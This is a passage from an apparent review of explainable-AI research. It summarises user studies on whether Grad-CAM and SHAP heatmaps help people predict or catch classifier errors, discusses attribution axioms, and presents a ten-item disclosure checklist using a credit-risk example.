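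| Task | No map | Unrelated map | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62.9 | 61.4 | 84.1 | 78.0 |
| Two families of leaves | 78.6 | 80.2 | 82.4 | 86.3 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 58.8 | 48.5 | 54.1 | 61.4 |

Heatmaps clearly helped with the huskies and wolves, where the model relied on backgrounds such as snow. Three of the six methods, including SmoothGrad, also helped significantly with the leaves over the whole experiment, but none helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows which regions of an image the model uses, but not what it uses in them. For example, highlighting the background is enough to reveal a reliance on snow, but highlighting an ear does not show which feature of the ear matters. Across the tasks, heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. But each task used only one pair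 of classes, so other differences between the tasks could explain this.

Scores on the deletion test did not predict which methods helped people. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of correctness more directly by building the heatmaps themselves. They showed 200 people curves that each had a peak or valley hidden among random fluctuations. A simulated AI classified each curve by which of the two it contained. The heatmap marked the location, but participants still had to work out what to look for there. After 20 practice trials with feedback, they predicted the AI's answers for 20 more curves.

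| Overlap of heatmap with the true location | Correct predictions (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

The comparison between the first two groups was inconclusive, but both less accurate groups did clearly worse than the first. Even with perfect maps, many people performed close to chance, and only 14 of 51 correctly described the pattern the AI used. A small gain in faithfulness may therefore make no difference to users, though a large loss can make a heatmap useless.

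Some user studies give participants an easier task. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants saw only the region of a picture that an explanation had selected, then named the object. They were right 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM, 89.7% with the paper's own method and 81.6% with PartitionSHAP. The paper calls this forward simulation, which usually means predicting a model's answers, but participants only had to recognize the object, so the test has the same weakness as the box test described earlier.

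### Catching a model's mistakes

Heatmaps have been less useful for deciding whether to accept a prediction. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people without AI expertise to judge whether an image classifier's answers were correct. Everyone saw the classifier's confidence, and some also saw a heatmap or three similar training images. The test deliberately included many difficult images and some altered to fool the classifier.

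| Shown with the answer | Everyday categories, % correct | Dog breeds, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Confidence and similar pictures | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated accuracy on an ordinary mix of unaltered photographs from the everyday categories. Heatmaps raised it from 84.8% with confidence alone to as much as 88.8%. But a map of prominent objects, made without using the classifier, improved accuracy by a similar amount, so the benefit may have come from drawing attention to the object rather than from explaining the classifier.

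*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 950 participants in total. When participants saw a Grad-CAM map for a model's identification of a bird species, they accepted 72.4% of the correct answers and 67.2% of the wrong ones. In another test, participants compared the heatmaps for four candidate answers and tried to choose the correct one. They succeeded 71.2% of the time when the model was right and 26.4% when it was wrong, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing.

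Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance of wrong answers to confirmation bias. But their study had no group without explanations, so participants might have accepted most answers anyway. A Grad-CAM map also shows evidence for whichever class the user asks about, so a wrong answer can come with a convincing map.

### Do axioms make scores trustworthy?

The argument for axioms is that their guarantees can benefit users who have never heard of them. If the scores satisfy completeness, they add up to the full difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. If they satisfy the dummy axiom for the model, an auditor can rely on any feature the model doesn't use to score zero. Sarpong and Commey describe a preference in biomedical work for methods that satisfy completeness and sensitivity.

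The objection is that these guarantees apply to a particular value function and baseline, and users who do not know which were used will assume their own. In Kaur and colleagues' study, one participant who did not fully understand SHAP said, "I figure they were showing SHAP values for a reason." This kind of trust comes from a tool's popularity and would be just as strong if the tool did not satisfy the axioms.

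The fraud study is further evidence against relying on axioms alone. All eight versions used the same formula and so satisfied the same axioms. Yet participants rated the version with a baseline of zeros significantly less clear than average, and the version that drew the absent features separately the clearest. The axioms may still protect users from some errors, but they do not determine whether users understand the result. Sarpong and Commey list as open questions which axioms people would endorse and whether satisfying those axioms makes explanations more useful.

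### What authors should disclose

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for papers that report attribution scores. The right-hand column summarizes their example of Shapley scores for a credit-risk model.

| What to report | Credit-risk example |
|---|---|
| Model and output explained | Boosted trees; probability of default |
| Definition of a feature, and any changes made for display | 14 columns of the data set |
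| Baseline | 1,000 samples from the training data |
| Meaning of absence | Marginal draws |
| Path, or method of sampling groups | Exact calculation for trees |
| Axioms satisfied and not satisfied | Completeness, symmetry, dummy, additivity and others |
| Approximation error and randomness | No sampling error |
| Sanity check | Little similarity to scores from a randomized model |
| Faithfulness and stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
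| Known failure modes | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict and the actual change when someone perturbs the input. The example is incomplete because it lacks a measure of stability, which is also on the checklist. The calculation is exact only for those 1,000 samples, and another 1,000 would give slightly different scores.

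The checklist would let another researcher reproduce the scores and see what they measure. It omits the output at the baseline, which an applicant would need to interpret a share, and evidence that the intended readers understood the explanation. A credit report could include the baseline output in one sentence: "Your predicted risk of default is 30%, the average for past applicants is 12%, and your income accounts for 5 of the 18 percentage points between them."
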